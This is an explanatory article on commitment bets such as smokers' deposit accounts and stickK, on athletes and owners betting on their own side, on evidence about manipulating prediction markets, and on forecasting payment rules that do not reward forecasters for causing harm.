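People who know that they tend to give in may be willing to stake money on keeping their resolutions, while those who wrongly expect to keep them see no need to. Woerner cites theory and two experiments suggesting that people who only partly foresee their lack of self-control can end up worse off, because they accept stakes that cost them money without changing what they do.

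### Smokers' deposits in the Philippines

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a commitment bet in an experiment with 2,000 smokers on the island of Mindanao. A local bank offered 781 of them a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Savers who then passed a urine test for traces of nicotine got their money back. If a saver failed or didn't take the test, the bank gave the money to charity.

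Only 83 people, or 11 percent, opened an account. They saved about 550 pesos ($11) on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income. At six months, 29 passed the test and 54 lost their money. Those who passed had saved nearly four times as much as those who failed, but this doesn't show that larger stakes work better, because people who expected to quit had less reason to limit their deposits.

The bank arranged the six-month test up to four weeks ahead, and a smoker could pass by giving up cigarettes for as little as a few days, so it was possible to get the deposit back without quitting for good. At twelve months the bank tested everyone it could find, with only a day or two of notice and no deposits at stake. Of the 29 people who had passed at six months, 15 failed or missed the second test. One woman who worked in a bar, where customers kept offering her cigarettes, said she had resisted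 for fear of losing her savings. She started smoking again soon after the one-year mark.

Smokers who received the offer were still 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass the test at twelve months than the control group, whose pass rate was between 9 and 15 percent. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who didn't take the test. The comparison includes everyone the bank approached, so it isn't distorted by keen quitters being more likely to open an account.

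The accounts alone can't explain the whole difference, however. Only 21 of the 83 savers passed at twelve months. If none of them would have quit otherwise, the accounts raised the quit rate among the 781 people who received the offer by 2.7 percentage points. If 9 percent of the savers would have quit anyway, as in the control group, the accounts added about 1.7 points. The rest may be luck, or the offer may have encouraged some people to quit without opening an account, as Giné and his colleagues acknowledge.

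The money at stake may not explain the whole effect either. A bank employee visited most savers each week to collect their deposits, and smokers were less likely to open an account without this service (4 percent) than with it (12 percent). Of the three economists, Karlan was president of stickK, a company that sells commitment bets online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.

### Deposits compared with rewards

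*Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared deposits with plain rewards. The trial enrolled 2,538 smokers who worked for the pharmacy company CVS Caremark or were friends or relatives of employees. Some could earn about $800 by staying off cigarettes for six months. Others had to put down $150 of their own money, and if they succeeded they would get it back along with about $650 in rewards. In a control group given only the usual help, 6.0 percent quit for six months.

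| | Rewards | Deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 90.0% | 13.7% |
| Quit, among everyone offered the program | 15.7% | 10.2% |
| Quit, among those who accepted | 17.1% | 52.3% |
| Estimated effect on those who accepted, compared with usual help | 10.7 points | 30.8 points |

The effect on everyone offered a program is the share who accept it multiplied by the effect on those who accept. This is 9.6 points for rewards (0.90 × 10.7) and 4.2 points for deposits (0.137 × 30.8). Deposits had a much larger effect on the people who accepted them, but about six in seven people turned them down. Deposits would have matched rewards overall if about 31 percent of people had accepted them and the additional people had responded as well as those who did accept.

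The quit rates of 52.3 percent for deposits and 17.1 percent for rewards make deposits look better than they are, because people willing to risk $150 were probably more likely to quit anyway. Among people who would have accepted either program, Halpern and colleagues estimated that deposits raised the quit rate by 13.2 points more than rewards did. If depositors were already more inclined to quit by the largest plausible amount, the advantage shrinks to 6.4 points, which could be due to chance. By twelve months, only about half of the successful quitters could still show that they weren't smoking, and only the reward programs still had a clear advantage over the usual help.

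Later research hasn't solved the problem of low take-up. *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Anderson, Horn and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that let low-income smokers in Connecticut stake the rewards they earned for quitting. When asked in advance, 26 of 59 people agreed to put future rewards at risk. In another group, people could decide only after earning the money, and none of the six who qualified agreed. This difference is consistent with present bias, although six people is a very small sample. Most of those who had agreed in advance never earned any money to stake, and the trial enrolled only 311 of a planned 1,500 people, so it couldn't show whether the deposits helped.

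The evidence for rewards is stronger. The 2026 review *Vaping cessation interventions* cites an analysis of 33 studies that found high-certainty evidence that incentives help people quit smoking long term, though a 2024 trial among poorer smokers found no significant benefit.

### Commercial services

On stickK, users set a goal and a deadline and can stake money on meeting it. If they fail, the money goes to a person they choose, a charity, stickK itself or an "anti-charity", which is an organization they oppose. stickK calls anti-charities its most popular option and claims that people are "300% more likely" to reach a goal with money at stake. As with the 52.3 percent in Halpern's trial, much of that figure is probably explained by who chooses to stake money.

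Beeminder, a rival service, charges users when they fall behind on a goal and pays them nothing for keeping up. One of its founders, who admits to a conflict of interest, objects on Beeminder's blog that anti-charities are "actively harming the world". An anti-charity may motivate users strongly, but when it fails to, the resulting donation can harm people outside the bet.

Users of the walking app StepBet bet that they will meet step goals, and the company pays the losers' deposits to the winners after taking a cut. *Put your money where your feet are* (de Buisonjé, Brosig and colleagues, 2023) covers 72,974 users, who typically staked $40 on meeting their goals for six weeks, and 73 percent of them succeeded. At that rate, with $40 stakes, the losers' deposits would come to about $15 per winner before the company's cut. Users walked 31 percent more than before, but the study had no control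 group, and people may join such an app when they are about to start walking more anyway.

### When other people can bet on failure

Before Beeminder became a business, its two founders each promised to pay $2,000 to a friend or relative if they missed any of their goals for the summer of 2010, such as eating fewer desserts. They auctioned the right to receive the money, and Beeminder reports that the winning bidders paid $65 each. Buying this right was like buying 2,000 event contracts on failure at about 3 cents each, which implies a 97 percent chance of success. Both founders met their goals.

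The auction gave each buyer a reason to hope for failure. A friend who could raise the chance of failure by 10 percentage points, perhaps by regularly bringing cake, would have gained $200 on average. In a later auction, a woman staked $600 on losing weight, and her mother bought the right to half the money if she failed.

In one deposit program in Halpern's trial, groups of six smokers competed for a shared pot, and the researchers kept members anonymous to each other to prevent this kind of sabotage. Large groups need this protection less. StepBet's challenges averaged 864 participants, so one more failed $40 bet would be worth only about 6 cents to each winner.

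Letting people win money by succeeding creates a different problem, because it attracts many who would have succeeded anyway and so have the most to gain. *Promoting healthy behaviour with financial incentives* describes a Dutch insurer whose exercise rewards became too expensive, partly because so many already active customers used them. The insurer overhauled the rewards as a result.

Woerner addressed this problem by matching people who were equally likely to exercise. In an experiment with 601 students at a university gym in Amsterdam, those who joined the bet earned €5 per visit, for up to eight visits in four weeks. Each also paid the average earnings of the others in their group, which was made up of students who had gone to the gym equally often in the previous four weeks. A quarter of the students offered the bet joined. Students offered the bet, whether or not they joined, averaged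 0.87 more visits than the control group, an increase of 38 percent. If the offer affected only those who joined, they made about 3.5 extra visits each.

People can manipulate the matching itself if they know about it in advance. A student could skip the gym for a month to be placed in a less active group. StepBet users could also walk less before joining, because the app bases their goals on up to 90 days of earlier steps.

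Letting people bet on their own failure is much riskier than letting them bet on their own success. Suppose traders think a student has an 80 percent chance of finishing a thesis by June, so contracts that pay $1 if the student misses the deadline cost $0.20. The student could buy 1,000 of them for $200, stop writing and collect $1,000. Once the student holds the contracts, they gain by missing the deadline unless finishing on time is worth more than $1,000 to them. Wary traders would refuse to sell so cheaply, and the price would no longer be a good guide to how the thesis was going.

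People can run markets on their own behavior on Manifold, a play-money site. Its launch post, *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*, gave the example "Will my date with [X] go well?" The person who asked the question also decided the answer, and Manifold acknowledged in the post that they might be dishonest. If they also bet, they could win by misreporting the result, without changing their behavior. Play money keeps the winnings small, but it also makes the bet a weaker incentive to change behavior.

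### What makes a stake harmful

The smokers' accounts in the Philippines were well designed because most of the benefit of quitting went to the smoker, the smoker could lose money only by failing, and the bank carried out the test. A boxer who bets on himself to lose also has an independent referee, but the referee can't prevent the harm because the boxer really does lose. His bet is harmful because it pays him to do badly at other people's expense. An employee who bets on missing a deadline has a similar motive.

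A bet on success can also do harm if pursuing that success hurts someone else. This is the main problem with athletes and managers betting on their own team.

### Athletes who back their own team

In August 1989 Pete Rose, the manager of the Cincinnati Reds, accepted a lifetime ban after an investigation into his betting. For nearly 15 years he denied betting on baseball. In 2004 he admitted that he had bet on the Reds but said he had never bet against them, according to Emory Law (2015). The penalty for betting on one's own team is a lifetime ban, according to *Pete Rose gets booted from baseball*, and the rule makes no exception for bets to win.

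A FindLaw column written before Rose's confession said there was arguably nothing wrong with such bets, and drew an analogy with corporate law. Companies often pay executives partly in shares so that they gain when the business does well, and a manager who bets on his team also gains when it wins.

Betting on one's own team to win differs from owning shares in one's own company, because a share's value depends on the company's whole future and a bet depends on one game. Suppose a manager has bet $10,000 at even odds that their team will win tonight. Using a tired relief pitcher would raise the chance of winning tonight from 50 to 55 percent but lower it by 4 percentage points in each of the next two games. The team's expected number of wins would fall, but the manager's expected payout would rise by $1,000. The pitcher, who has no share in the bet, might also get hurt.

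A manager who bets on some games but not others has less reason to win the games he leaves out, and bookmakers may learn something from his choices. If he runs up debts, gamblers may press him to lose games as repayment. Rose's bets were much less harmful than bets against the Reds would have been, but they still gave him interests that his team didn't share.

Horse racing has often restricted people's bets according to which side they take. The Jockey Club (2003) announced that British owners, trainers and stable staff could no longer "lay" their own horses (bet on them to lose). A Minnesota rule quoted in the University of Arizona's *Trainer Wagering Restriction* let owners, trainers and jockeys bet on a horse to win only if it was their own.

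Even this distinction can be hard to apply, because a bettor can change sides. Racing Post's *Owners could be in breach of rules if using cash-out for bets* describes two owners who received one-year bans after betting both for and against their horse, Near Kettering. Overall, they stood to gain if he won. They had bet against him partly to keep his odds from shortening before the race and partly to recover their stake if he lost.

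Suppose an owner bets £100 at 10 to 1, and during the race the odds shorten to even money. If the owner now bets £100 against the horse, they make £900 if it wins and break even if it loses, so they still want it to win. If they bet £550 against it, they make £450 either way. If they bet more than that, they would rather it lost, like a lender who has bought too much default protection. Many bookmakers also let customers "cash out" by selling back a bet before the race is over. The British Horseracing Authority, which now regulates the sport, indicated that it saw this as a potential threat to integrity, since an owner who cashes out may no longer have any money on the horse.

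## Whether manipulators make market forecasts less accurate

The owners of Near Kettering bet against their own horse partly to keep his odds from shortening. This was a small attempt at price manipulation, which does not change the event. Election markets attract larger attempts because voters, donors and journalists use the prices to judge who is winning. Price manipulators can make a forecast less accurate, although some economists argue that they indirectly make it more accurate. Traders who change the event can also make the forecast more accurate while harming someone else.

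### Attempts to move election prices

In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) studied three election markets: the website TradeSports in 2004, New York betting from 1880 to 1944, and the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange at the University of Iowa, in 2000.

On October 15, 2004, a single TradeSports trader sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 within minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its old level. After a 13-point fall a month earlier, the price took about 45 minutes to recover.

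The October trader put up only about $20,000 and would have lost a little over a tenth of it by buying the contracts back at once. The *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000, covered the fall in price. Nobody knows what the trader wanted, but if it was publicity, a fall lasting a few minutes was enough to get it.

In New York, party officials openly bet large sums. Bets on the 1916 presidential race totaled about $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Newspapers printed 46 accusations of foul play over the whole period, 19 of which alleged deliberate attempts to move the odds. The other 27 alleged bluffs or staged bets between allies, which had little or no effect on prices.

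After alleged manipulation in favor of a Democrat in a presidential race, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 cents, then fell back sharply on the second day. After alleged manipulation in favor of a Republican, the Democrat's price fell by about 2 cents for a day. When Rhode and Strumpf added state and city races, the Democrat's price was still above its earlier range five days after alleged manipulation in the Democrat's favor. These findings depend on newspaper accusations. Reporters may have looked for manipulation only after the odds moved, and real news could have caused the movement.

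The Iowa evidence is better because one of the two economists made the trades himself. In 2000 he made 11 planned trades totaling $3,116, about 2 percent of all trading in the market. He used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones stock index to choose which party to favor, so the trades were not based on any information. Half of their effect on prices disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve, even though he traded late in the evening, when few people were watching.

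The Iowa Electronic Markets offered two linked contracts, one on who would win the most votes and one on each party's share of the vote. When an economist pushed the price of only one, the price of the other did not move much, so other traders apparently didn't mistake his orders for news about the race.

Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a far more expensive attempt at manipulation in the 2012 records of Intrade, an Irish exchange. On Election Day, somebody offered to buy more than 40,000 contracts on Mitt Romney at 28 to 30 percent of their face value, and to sell more than 35,000 on Barack Obama at 70 to 71 percent. Other traders had to fill these orders before they could push Romney's price below 28 percent or Obama's above 71 percent.

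Obama's price was rising on Betfair, a British rival, but on Intrade it barely moved for several hours. At 7:30 p.m. Eastern time, pushing the price past the trader's orders would have taken over $100,000, and other traders had no quick way to send new money to the exchange. At about 9 p.m., just as the last swing state closed its polls, the trader withdrew and Obama's price jumped to Betfair's level. The trader had spent more than $375,000 in the previous 90 minutes and lost almost $6.9 million over the campaign.

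The trader may have sincerely expected Romney to win, but Romney contracts were cheaper on Betfair, although Americans found that exchange harder to use. Rothschild and Sethi also doubted that the trader was protecting investments in shares, because share prices had dipped slightly when Obama did badly in the first debate. They thought the most likely aim was to keep Romney's supporters donating, volunteering and voting. If so, the plan probably failed, since people comparing the two exchanges noticed the strange orders that afternoon.

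| Attempt | Effect on the price | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| New York presidential races, alleged pushes for Democrats | up about 12 cents | about two days |
| New York presidential races, alleged pushes for Republicans | down about 2 cents for the Democrat | about one day |
| Iowa, 2000 | up or down about 4 percent on average | up to 12 hours |
| TradeSports, September 13, 2004 | down 13 points | about 45 minutes after the selling |
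| TradeSports, October 15, 2004 | down 44 points | about 3 minutes after the selling |
| Intrade, 2012 | kept Romney near 30 and Obama near 70 | several hours on Election Day, with a smaller effect over several days |

The best-known suspect since then is a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket in 2024. The bet temporarily raised Trump's price, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026). But a large bet isn't necessarily manipulation. The trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that he only wanted to make money, and he made a profit when Trump won. Whether he distorted the price, and for how long, depends on Trump's true chances, which nobody can measure for a single election.

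### Why a manipulator can attract better-informed traders

Whoever sold Bush contracts at 10 gave buyers an easy profit. In 2009 the economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea turned this observation into a mathematical argument in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, adapting a standard model of financial markets that Albert Kyle published in 1985.

In Kyle's model, dealers see only the total of all orders, so they can't tell informed orders from uninformed ones, and they set the price based on that total. Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator who wants the price to be near some target. If everyone knows that the manipulator tends to want a high price, the dealers adjust for the buying they expect, and on average the manipulator has no effect on the price.

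Dealers can't correct for the unpredictable part of the manipulator's orders, but that part also helps hide the informed traders' orders. Informed traders can therefore bet more before the price moves against them, and their extra bets offset the extra noise. The informed traders gain the money the manipulator loses, which makes research more profitable. More people therefore do research, and the price becomes more accurate.

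The arithmetic is easiest in Kyle's original setting. Suppose *n* traders have all done the research needed to learn what a contract is really worth. Each of them then makes an expected profit of

K / ((n + 1)√n),

where K is proportional to the typical size of the uninformed orders. The price eliminates n/(n + 1) of the uncertainty about the contract's value, as measured by its variance.

Suppose research costs $1,000 and K is $3,000. One informed trader makes $1,500 before research costs, but two would make only about $710 each, so only one person does the research and the price eliminates half the uncertainty. If a manipulator doubles the typical size of the uninformed orders, K rises to $6,000. Two informed traders would then make about $1,410 each, and three would make about $870 each, so a second person does the research and the price eliminates two-thirds of the uncertainty.

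The argument holds only if informed traders have enough time and money to respond. On Intrade, people who knew that Obama was ahead could see a profitable trade but couldn't quickly deposit the money to make it. Traders must also be able to research the question. A manipulator who moves the price of a contract on a secret military decision may attract nobody who knows the price is wrong.

### Laboratory tests

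Hanson, Oprea and David Porter had already tested part of this idea in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. Participants received clues about an asset's value and then traded it. Some also received a bonus that depended on the median price, which gave them a reason to distort it. These manipulators made biased offers, but the other traders adjusted the prices they were willing to accept, and the market was no less accurate than without the bonus.

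This supports the claim that traders can correct for manipulation they expect. The experiment didn't test whether manipulators prompt other traders to do research, because participants received their clues for free. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* notes that the market failed to combine the traders' clues fully even without manipulators. This makes damage from manipulation harder to detect, because prices were already poor.

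By contrast, a later experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter found that manipulators did make prices less useful for forecasting. They added forecasters who watched the market without trading and made decisions based on it. Prices improved these forecasts when there were no manipulators, but contained no useful information when there were. Inexperienced forecasters in the manipulated markets tended to get the answer backward.

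*Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment with a market that worked well when nobody interfered. Each of the 14 sessions had eight traders and four managers and ran for 14 rounds. In each round, a computer randomly picked one of three states as the true one. It then told half of the traders that one of the other two states was false, and told the other half that the remaining one was false. The traders therefore had to combine their information to identify the true state.

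The traders had two minutes to trade three contracts, one for each state. The managers then saw the prices and voted for one of three policies or the status quo. Each manager earned 400 units of experimental money if the policy that matched the true state won, lost 400 if either of the other policies won, and earned 100 if the status quo won. A tied vote went to the status quo.

In some rounds, two of the traders would each earn 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half of the sessions, the experimenters announced when these manipulators were present. In the rest, the other participants knew only that there was a 50 percent chance that manipulators were present.

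Without manipulators, the prices identified the true state more than 90 percent of the time. With them, the figure fell to 75 percent if everyone knew about the manipulators and 68 percent if they didn't. If the prices point to the right policy with probability p, following them earns a manager an average of

400p − 400(1 − p) = 800p − 400.

This exceeds the status quo payoff whenever p is above 62.5 percent. At 68 percent, following the prices would have earned 144 units on average, so even the manipulated prices were worth using.

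But managers often refused to use the market prices. When they suspected manipulation but there was none, they gave up 37 percent of what they could have gained from the policies. When manipulators were present, managers earned less on average than they would have by ignoring the market and always choosing the status quo. They sometimes voted for a policy that the prices didn't favor, which was worse than keeping the status quo.

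A price manipulator can therefore do harm without moving the price. The managers may have been too suspicious because they had only a few rounds to learn how reliable the market was. Executives who have watched a market for years might trust it more. But a study by Maciejovsky and Budescu also found distrust of markets. Its participants trusted group discussions with manipulators more than markets with manipulators, even though the markets gave better answers.

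### Random price shocks on Manifold

Researchers who study real manipulation attempts have to guess what the price would have been without them. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) avoided this problem by pushing prices at random in 817 markets on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. In about a third of the markets they bought "yes" contracts until the price had risen by 5 percentage points. In another third they bought "no" contracts until it had fallen by 5 points, and they left the rest alone.

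The pushes created a 10-point gap between the average prices in the "yes" and "no" groups. Other traders did not fully correct the pushes within 60 days. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

The result contradicts the older view that manipulation has little effect after a short time. In a racetrack experiment that Colin Camerer published in 1998, the effect of random bets on particular horses disappeared within about 20 minutes, although he canceled the bets after about 12 minutes.

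Rasooly and Rozzi offer two explanations for the slow recovery on Manifold. Traders have limited money and dislike risk, so each corrects only part of an error. In one of their simulations, with 11 traders who ignored the price when forming their opinions, the price moved only about 40 percent of the way back. Traders may also treat the price as evidence. Someone who sees a price of 55 percent may assume that other people know something, and if everyone adopts the market's price as their own opinion, nobody has a reason to correct it.

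The differences between markets fit these explanations. About 9 percent of the questions also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site that gave traders a separate estimate. Within a week, traders reversed 47 percent of the push in those markets and 23 percent in the others, although a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. Traders reversed 33 percent of the push in markets with an above-average number of participants and 17 percent in smaller ones.

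The markets were tiny, however. Manifold used its own currency, which users could give to charity at a rate of $1 for 100 units. At that rate, trading in the average market had totaled about $19 and no push cost more than $2, so a trader who noticed the error had almost nothing to gain by fixing it.

To test whether cash mattered, Rasooly and Rozzi ran a smaller experiment on 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the two groups narrowed but hadn't closed after six days, when Manifold suspended most of the markets. Among markets with recent trading, the price recovered by 43 percent, compared with 51 percent in the original experiment. Cash made no obvious difference, but these markets were also small.

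The pushes lasted a long time but had little effect on average accuracy. Under the quadratic rule, moving a price by 5 points in a random direction adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected loss. After 60 days, the remaining error of about 2.8 points added less than 0.001. Even a perfect forecast of an event with a 30 percent chance has an expected loss of 0.21, so the difference would be too small to notice in a market's record. A small push can matter more in a close election, where moving a candidate's price from 48 to 53 percent changes who appears to be winning.

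Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the price changes they caused lasted partly because they were small enough to look plausible. A 44-point fall on TradeSports may have disappeared within minutes because it was too large to look plausible, although traders there also had far more money available to correct it. A manipulator might therefore do better with many small purchases over time than with one large one.

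### A simulation of very large bettors

Since 2024, some exchanges have accepted much larger bets than Iowa or Manifold did. Smart and colleagues ran a computer simulation of an election market in which one bettor, or "whale", had a large share of the money. The other 100 bettors regularly received slightly inaccurate information about public opinion. The whale always valued the contract at $0.60, although the true value started at $0.50.

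The whale needed about 40 percent of all the money to cause a substantial error, which is roughly 67 times the budget of an average bettor. Smart and colleagues also derived a simple approximation for the error once the price has settled:

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's own error.

If the whale has 40 percent of the money and values the contract 10 cents too high, it raises the price by about 4 cents. To raise the price by 10 cents with a quarter of the money, it would have to act as if the contract were worth 40 cents more than it is. The error lasts as long as the whale keeps its share of the money and its valuation.

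The market took longer to recover when the other bettors were slow to change their minds. It made little difference if bettors copied the market price moderately, but when they copied it entirely, recovery was slower and the price sometimes swung back and forth. Well-informed bettors made money from the whale's mistake, which is consistent with Hanson and Oprea's argument. But the simulation had a fixed number of bettors and gave them information for free, so it couldn't show whether the profits would lead anyone to do more research.

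The simulation probably overstates how well real markets resist manipulation, because its bettors kept receiving new information about the truth, while many Manifold traders had little information besides the price. Prices seem to recover quickly when other traders have independent information, enough money, and time to act. Without these, a modest distortion can last for weeks.

### Traders who change the event

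All these studies assume that traders can predict the event but not change it, so a price that moves away from the event's true probability is a worse forecast. A trader who can change the event may instead make the outcome match the price.

Manipulators can make forecasts less accurate in the game studied by Chakraborty and Das, in which Alice and Bob trade in turn and the result is the average of their votes. The game has two kinds of equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own plan. Alice sets an honest price if Bob is likely enough to stay out of the market, and otherwise sets one that invites him to collude.

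Suppose the market uses the quadratic rule and starts at one half. Alice thinks there is a 75 percent chance that Bob has good news and would honestly vote 1. If there is a 98 percent chance that he stays out of the market, she plans to vote 1 herself and reports the result she expects, about 0.87.

That price is risky when Bob is more likely to trade, because above 0.75 he gains more by voting against Alice. She therefore stops at exactly 0.75. If Bob then trades, he moves the price to 1, both vote 1, and Alice takes three-quarters of their combined winnings. In Chakraborty and Das's example, Alice prefers collusion unless the chance that Bob doesn't trade is above 95.4 percent, so a 5 percent chance that he trades is enough.

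The closing prices show how little accuracy has to do with honesty:

| Alice's strategy | If Bob trades | If Bob stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Honest price | closing price equals the result | closing price is the result Alice expected |
| Invitation to collude | closing price equals the result | closing price is stuck at 0.75, whatever Alice knows about the result |

Suppose that Alice has good news about a project, Bob has bad news, and their votes decide its official rating. If Bob trades in a market on the rating, the closing price predicts it perfectly, whether or not the two collude. Without a market, Alice would vote 1 and Bob would vote 0, so the rating would be one half. If they collude, both vote 1 and the market correctly predicts a rating of 1, but neither the rating nor the forecast reflects Bob's bad news.

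Even if Alice sets the price honestly, she may not vote honestly. She wants the result to be far from one half, where the market started, so she may vote the way she expects Bob to, whatever she thinks of the project. The price she set is then an accurate forecast, but her bet has changed the result.

When people who don't trade also vote, Bob can no longer be sure of the result. Chakraborty and Das sketch a case where he then decides whether to side with Alice based on what he knows, so his trade reveals his information even when hers doesn't.

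### Why an accurate forecast can hide the damage

Imagine a market on whether a delivery will be late. The chance is 0.30 if nobody interferes, and an honest price of 0.30 has an average quadratic loss of 0.21. A fixer then raises the chance of a late delivery to 0.95. Using the formula from the first section, the average loss is (price − chance)² + chance × (1 − chance):

| | Chance of late delivery | Price | Average loss |
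|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Fixer interferes and the price follows | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Fixer interferes and the price doesn't move | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Traders wrongly expect a fix | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

A fixer can make the forecast better or worse, depending on how much other traders find out. If the price adjusts to reflect the fix, the forecast's loss falls by about three-quarters. The forecast is then better than it could have been without the fix, because the event has become easier to predict. If the fix stays hidden, the loss more than doubles.

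The damage to the customer is the same whether or not the market price reflects the manipulation. If a late delivery costs the customer $1 million, the fixer has raised the expected cost from $300,000 to $950,000. An accurate price may give the customer time to find another supplier, but it doesn't undo the delay or take away the fixer's profit. Someone who bought contracts at $0.30 expects to make $0.65 on each, whether the price later rises to $0.90 or stays at $0.30.

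A trader can also make a forecast less accurate by doing something helpful. Suppose a contract pays out if a delivery is on time, which has a 0.30 chance, and an employee who has bet that it will be works through several weekends to raise the chance to 0.95. If nobody else notices, the price stays at 0.30 and the average loss is 0.47. The market scores very badly on accuracy, although the customer is much better off.

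Researchers usually check a market's accuracy by collecting all the contracts that traded at around 0.90 and counting how many paid out. If the fixer's event is typical of the group, about 95 percent of them pay out, and the market looks slightly too cautious. The count would be the same if all of those events had been likely from the start, so this check also cannot show whether traders manipulated the outcomes.

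The result also depends on when researchers record the price. Suppose the fixer acts on the first day of a 30-day market, the price stays at 0.30 for 29 days, and the news leaks on the last day. The average loss is 0.05 for the closing price but about 0.46 over the whole month. Researchers who used only closing prices would rate the market as very accurate, even though its price misled people for almost the whole month.

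From a price of 0.90, the customer can infer that the delivery will probably be late, but not whether it would have been late without the market. They need to know that to decide whether the market should exist. A manager who looks only at the price might blame a weak supplier for a delay that a bettor caused.

To measure the harm, researchers have to compare events that have a market with similar events that don't. Dai and colleagues did this with Bitcoin prices before and after Polymarket launched its contracts.

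A company could test whether markets delay deliveries by randomly choosing which deliveries have a market, in the kind of trial that Cowgill and Zitzewitz planned at Google. If 40 percent of deliveries with a market were late, compared with 30 percent of those without one, and there were enough deliveries to rule out chance, the company would know that the markets were causing delays, even if every price had been perfectly accurate.

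## Payment rules that do not reward forecasters for harm

A company that finds its prediction market is delaying deliveries could close the market or change how it pays forecasters. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) asked whether a principal, the party that pays for forecasts and cares how the event turns out, can buy honest forecasts without ever rewarding a forecaster for making the outcome worse. They called payment rules that meet this condition principal-aligned. Their examples of where such rules are needed included a market on terrorist attacks and an in-house market on a product launch that an employee could sabotage. Principal-aligned rules are simple to build for one forecaster but become expensive when there are many.

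### A rule for two outcomes

Suppose a company wants a delivery to be on time and asks a forecaster for the probability, p. Let G(p) be the average payment to an honest forecaster who believes p. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, restate a standard theorem: a rule is proper exactly when G is convex (its graph never bends downward) and the payments for each report lie on the line that touches the graph at that report. A forecaster who reports p therefore receives

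G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the delivery is on time, and

G(p) − pG′(p) if it is late,

where G′(p) is the slope of the graph at p. Honesty is the best policy because a line that touches a convex graph never rises above it. Someone who believes p but reports something else earns, on average, the height of the wrong line at p, which is at most G(p).

The forecaster is paid G′(p) more for an on-time delivery than for a late one, so they gain from a late delivery if the slope of G is negative at p. The rule is principal-aligned when G never decreases. The same condition also covers a forecaster who interferes before reporting, because their average payment is G(p), and lowering p can't increase it.

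The quadratic rule, which charges the square of the forecaster's error, comes from G(p) = p² − p. This function decreases until p reaches one half, so a forecaster who reports a probability below one half is better off if the project is late. For example, a forecaster who reports a 0.2 probability that the project will be on time loses 0.64 if it is on time and 0.04 if it is late.

If G(p) = p², the slope is 2p, which is never negative. The rule then pays 2p − p² if the delivery is on time and −p² if it is late, so a forecaster who said 0.2 gains 0.36 or loses 0.04.

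Like the ordinary rule, this one is proper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports r expects to receive p² − (r − p)² on average, which is highest when r equals p.

The aligned rule is the ordinary rule plus a bonus of 1 for an on-time delivery. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so it gives nobody a reason to lie. A forecaster who reported zero would gain the most from a late delivery, and the bonus is just large enough to cancel that gain.

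Adding 1 to every payment keeps them all from going negative. If each unit is worth $1,000, the two rules pay:

| Report | Ordinary, on time | Ordinary, late | Aligned, on time | Aligned, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.2 | $360 | $960 | $1,360 | $960 |
| 0.5 | $750 | $750 | $1,750 | $750 |
| 0.8 | $960 | $360 | $1,960 | $360 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

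Suppose the chance of an on-time delivery is 0.5 and the forecaster could lower it to 0.1 before reporting. This sabotage would raise their average payment from $750 to $910 under the ordinary rule, but lower it from $1,250 to $1,010 under the aligned rule.

### More than two outcomes

With three outcomes, a rule that pays more for better outcomes can still reward harm. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth $100,000 to the company, a delivery a week late is worth $60,000, and no delivery is worth nothing. An employee who expects to be a week late might take a shortcut that has an even chance of finishing on time or ruining the product. The shortcut lowers the average value to the company from $60,000 to $50,000. But if the rule pays $1,000, $300 and nothing for the three outcomes, the shortcut raises the employee's average payment from $300 to $500.

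To rule out every harmful gamble, the payment for a week's delay must lie exactly 60 percent of the way from the worst payment to the best. More generally, each report's payments must rise linearly with the value of the outcome. Such a rule can reveal the average value a forecaster expects, but not the probability they assign to each outcome. For example, someone sure of a week's delay would expect the same payment from any given report as someone who sees a 60 percent chance of an on-time delivery and a 40 percent chance of none.

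Shi and colleagues also considered forecasters whose actions are restricted, and found that more rules are aligned in that case. For example, if employees can slow the work but can't gamble with it, the only requirement is that the company pay less for worse outcomes, and it can again ask for all three probabilities.

### Why many forecasters cost so much more

Robin Hanson proposed market scoring rules, like the one Alice and Bob used, as a way to run a market in which a lone trader can always trade. The company sets a starting forecast, and anyone who changes it receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. With the ordinary quadratic rule, a starting forecast of 0.5 and $1,000 per unit, three traders might do as follows:

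| Trader | Changes the forecast | If on time | If late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | from 0.5 to 0.7 | +$160 | −$240 |
| Ben | from 0.7 to 0.6 | −$70 | +$130 |
| Cara | from 0.6 to 0.8 | +$120 | −$280 |
| All three | from 0.5 to 0.8 | +$210 | −$390 |

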